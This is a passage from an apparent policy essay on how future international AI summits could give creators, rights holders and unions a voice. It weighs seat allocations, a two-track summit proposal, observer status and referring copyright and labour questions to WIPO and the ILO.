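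The great powers had also changed their positions. Donald Trump's administration dropped earlier American safety initiatives in January 2025, and the White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to TIME, China was almost absent from the New Delhi summit, which its rival India hosted in the week of Chinese New Year. Removing culture and jobs from the programme would not have solved either problem.

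A broad programme may still have made it easier to neglect safety. A host with seven themes can neglect one and still fill a week with events, whereas the British would have had nothing left without safety. Four summits are too few to rule this out. But a guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast argued that broadening was necessary to build a safety agenda that the rest of the world could join. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, also told Transformer that the safety field had done badly at including poorer countries.

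### Thirty-eight seats or one

A host who wants to include rights holders still has to decide how many to invite. Suppose the next summit has a closed meeting of 100 people, and each of the 38 organisations that signed the creative sector's charter in Paris asks for a seat. If the host gives one seat each to these organisations and to the 27 visiting governments and seven international organisations that attended the Bletchley summit, 28 seats remain for all the AI developers, universities and campaign groups, which together had 86 places at Bletchley.

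If a 90-minute session were divided equally among everyone present, the signatories would have about 34 minutes. They would agree on much of what they said, since they all signed the same five principles. Translators, teachers and radiologists could also reasonably ask why they had no seats.

With one shared seat, the signatories would have 54 seconds to speak and would find it difficult to choose who fills the seat. In a simple vote, the 19 publishers', labels' and film-industry bodies would be one vote short of a majority. The 12 organisations of creators, performers and media workers would also be one vote short, even if all seven federations of collecting societies voted with them. A collecting society might be the natural compromise, because its members often include both creators and companies. Taking turns would be fairer in theory, but at one summit a year the last organisation would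 wait until the 2060s.

The winning representative could read out the charter, but ministers would soon ask a question it doesn't answer. If a developer offered to publish its sources in exchange for an opt-out system, a large publisher might be interested, because it can reserve its whole catalogue in an afternoon. An illustrators' association would probably refuse. The representative also couldn't speak for both labels and musicians on how to divide a licence fee between them.

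Separate seats for companies that own rights and for people who create and perform would be better than one shared seat, because the host would at least hear when the two groups disagreed. The ILO separates employers from workers for much the same reason. A union would need a third seat to represent workers who own no copyright, such as camera assistants. Three seats in 100 is a modest request.

### Separate tracks, observers and referrals

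*The Future of the AI Summit Series* proposes a compromise with two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI. The memo suggests 16 possible members, including the United States, China, India and the EU, along with the leading AI companies. Track 2 would be open to more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The host would set its agenda. A July 2026 update repeats the proposal, which is meant to keep wider public participation from coming at the expense of work on frontier AI.

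This would protect the discussion of severe risks, but it would offer creators less than it seems to. The memo recommends concentrating political declarations on Track 1, which the companies would also attend. A songwriters' federation in Track 2 could therefore end up speaking about training data without the developers present, which is roughly what happened in Paris. A host could also leave copyright out of Track 2 entirely. The memo expresses doubt that subjects such as the future of work and culture, which France added, all need coordination at this level.

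The proposal would suit creators and workers better if Track 2 could send a few written questions to the companies in Track 1 and publish the answers. A union might ask how many customer-service conversations a company's models handle each month, and an authors' society might ask whether the company keeps a record of the books it trains on. Officials could handle these questions without taking much of the ministers' time.

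A host could also offer observer status to the three representatives above for sessions on training data and jobs, and ask them to leave when ministers discuss how to prevent a biological attack. The memo proposes the same status for AI companies if only governments can be full members. Admitting the representatives as observers would have little downside and would remove an obvious unfairness, since developers can now discuss their data with ministers while the people who produced it are absent.

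Observers gain more from a summit if they can read the drafts beforehand. An observer who first saw the New Delhi declaration at the venue would have come too late to change much beyond minor wording. At a 2026 meeting in Geneva, according to the Global Network Initiative, participants complained that international AI governance had not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for the communities AI affects. To avoid the same failing, summit organisers would have to send the relevant drafts to creators and unions at the same time as to companies.

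A third option is to keep the summit narrow and refer other subjects to bodies that must report back. Britain tried a weaker version in 2023, when it left creators' concerns to the Intellectual Property Office, where talks ended without a code. The memo's proposed links with the UN would mainly involve matching timetables and sharing information, which would not prevent a similar failure. A useful referral would give a named organisation a specific question and a deadline, and AI companies would agree to supply evidence.

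A summit declaration alone can't make such links binding. Governments could make them firmer by proposing the same item at WIPO or the ILO, where most are members, or by putting a deadline in national law. The statutory deadline that the House of Lords secured did at least produce the British report on copyright and AI.

A referral would suit most copyright questions, including exceptions, licences and payment, because governments have to settle these in law and can do so without a summit. The ILO is the better forum for workers' rights to consultation and explanation, since unions can vote there. Summits could take up records of training data and figures on how businesses use AI, because the companies that hold them send their leaders to the summits. In Geneva, ministers could ask those companies to keep the records and publish the figures by the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates,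 and ask WIPO to report by then on who should be able to inspect the records.
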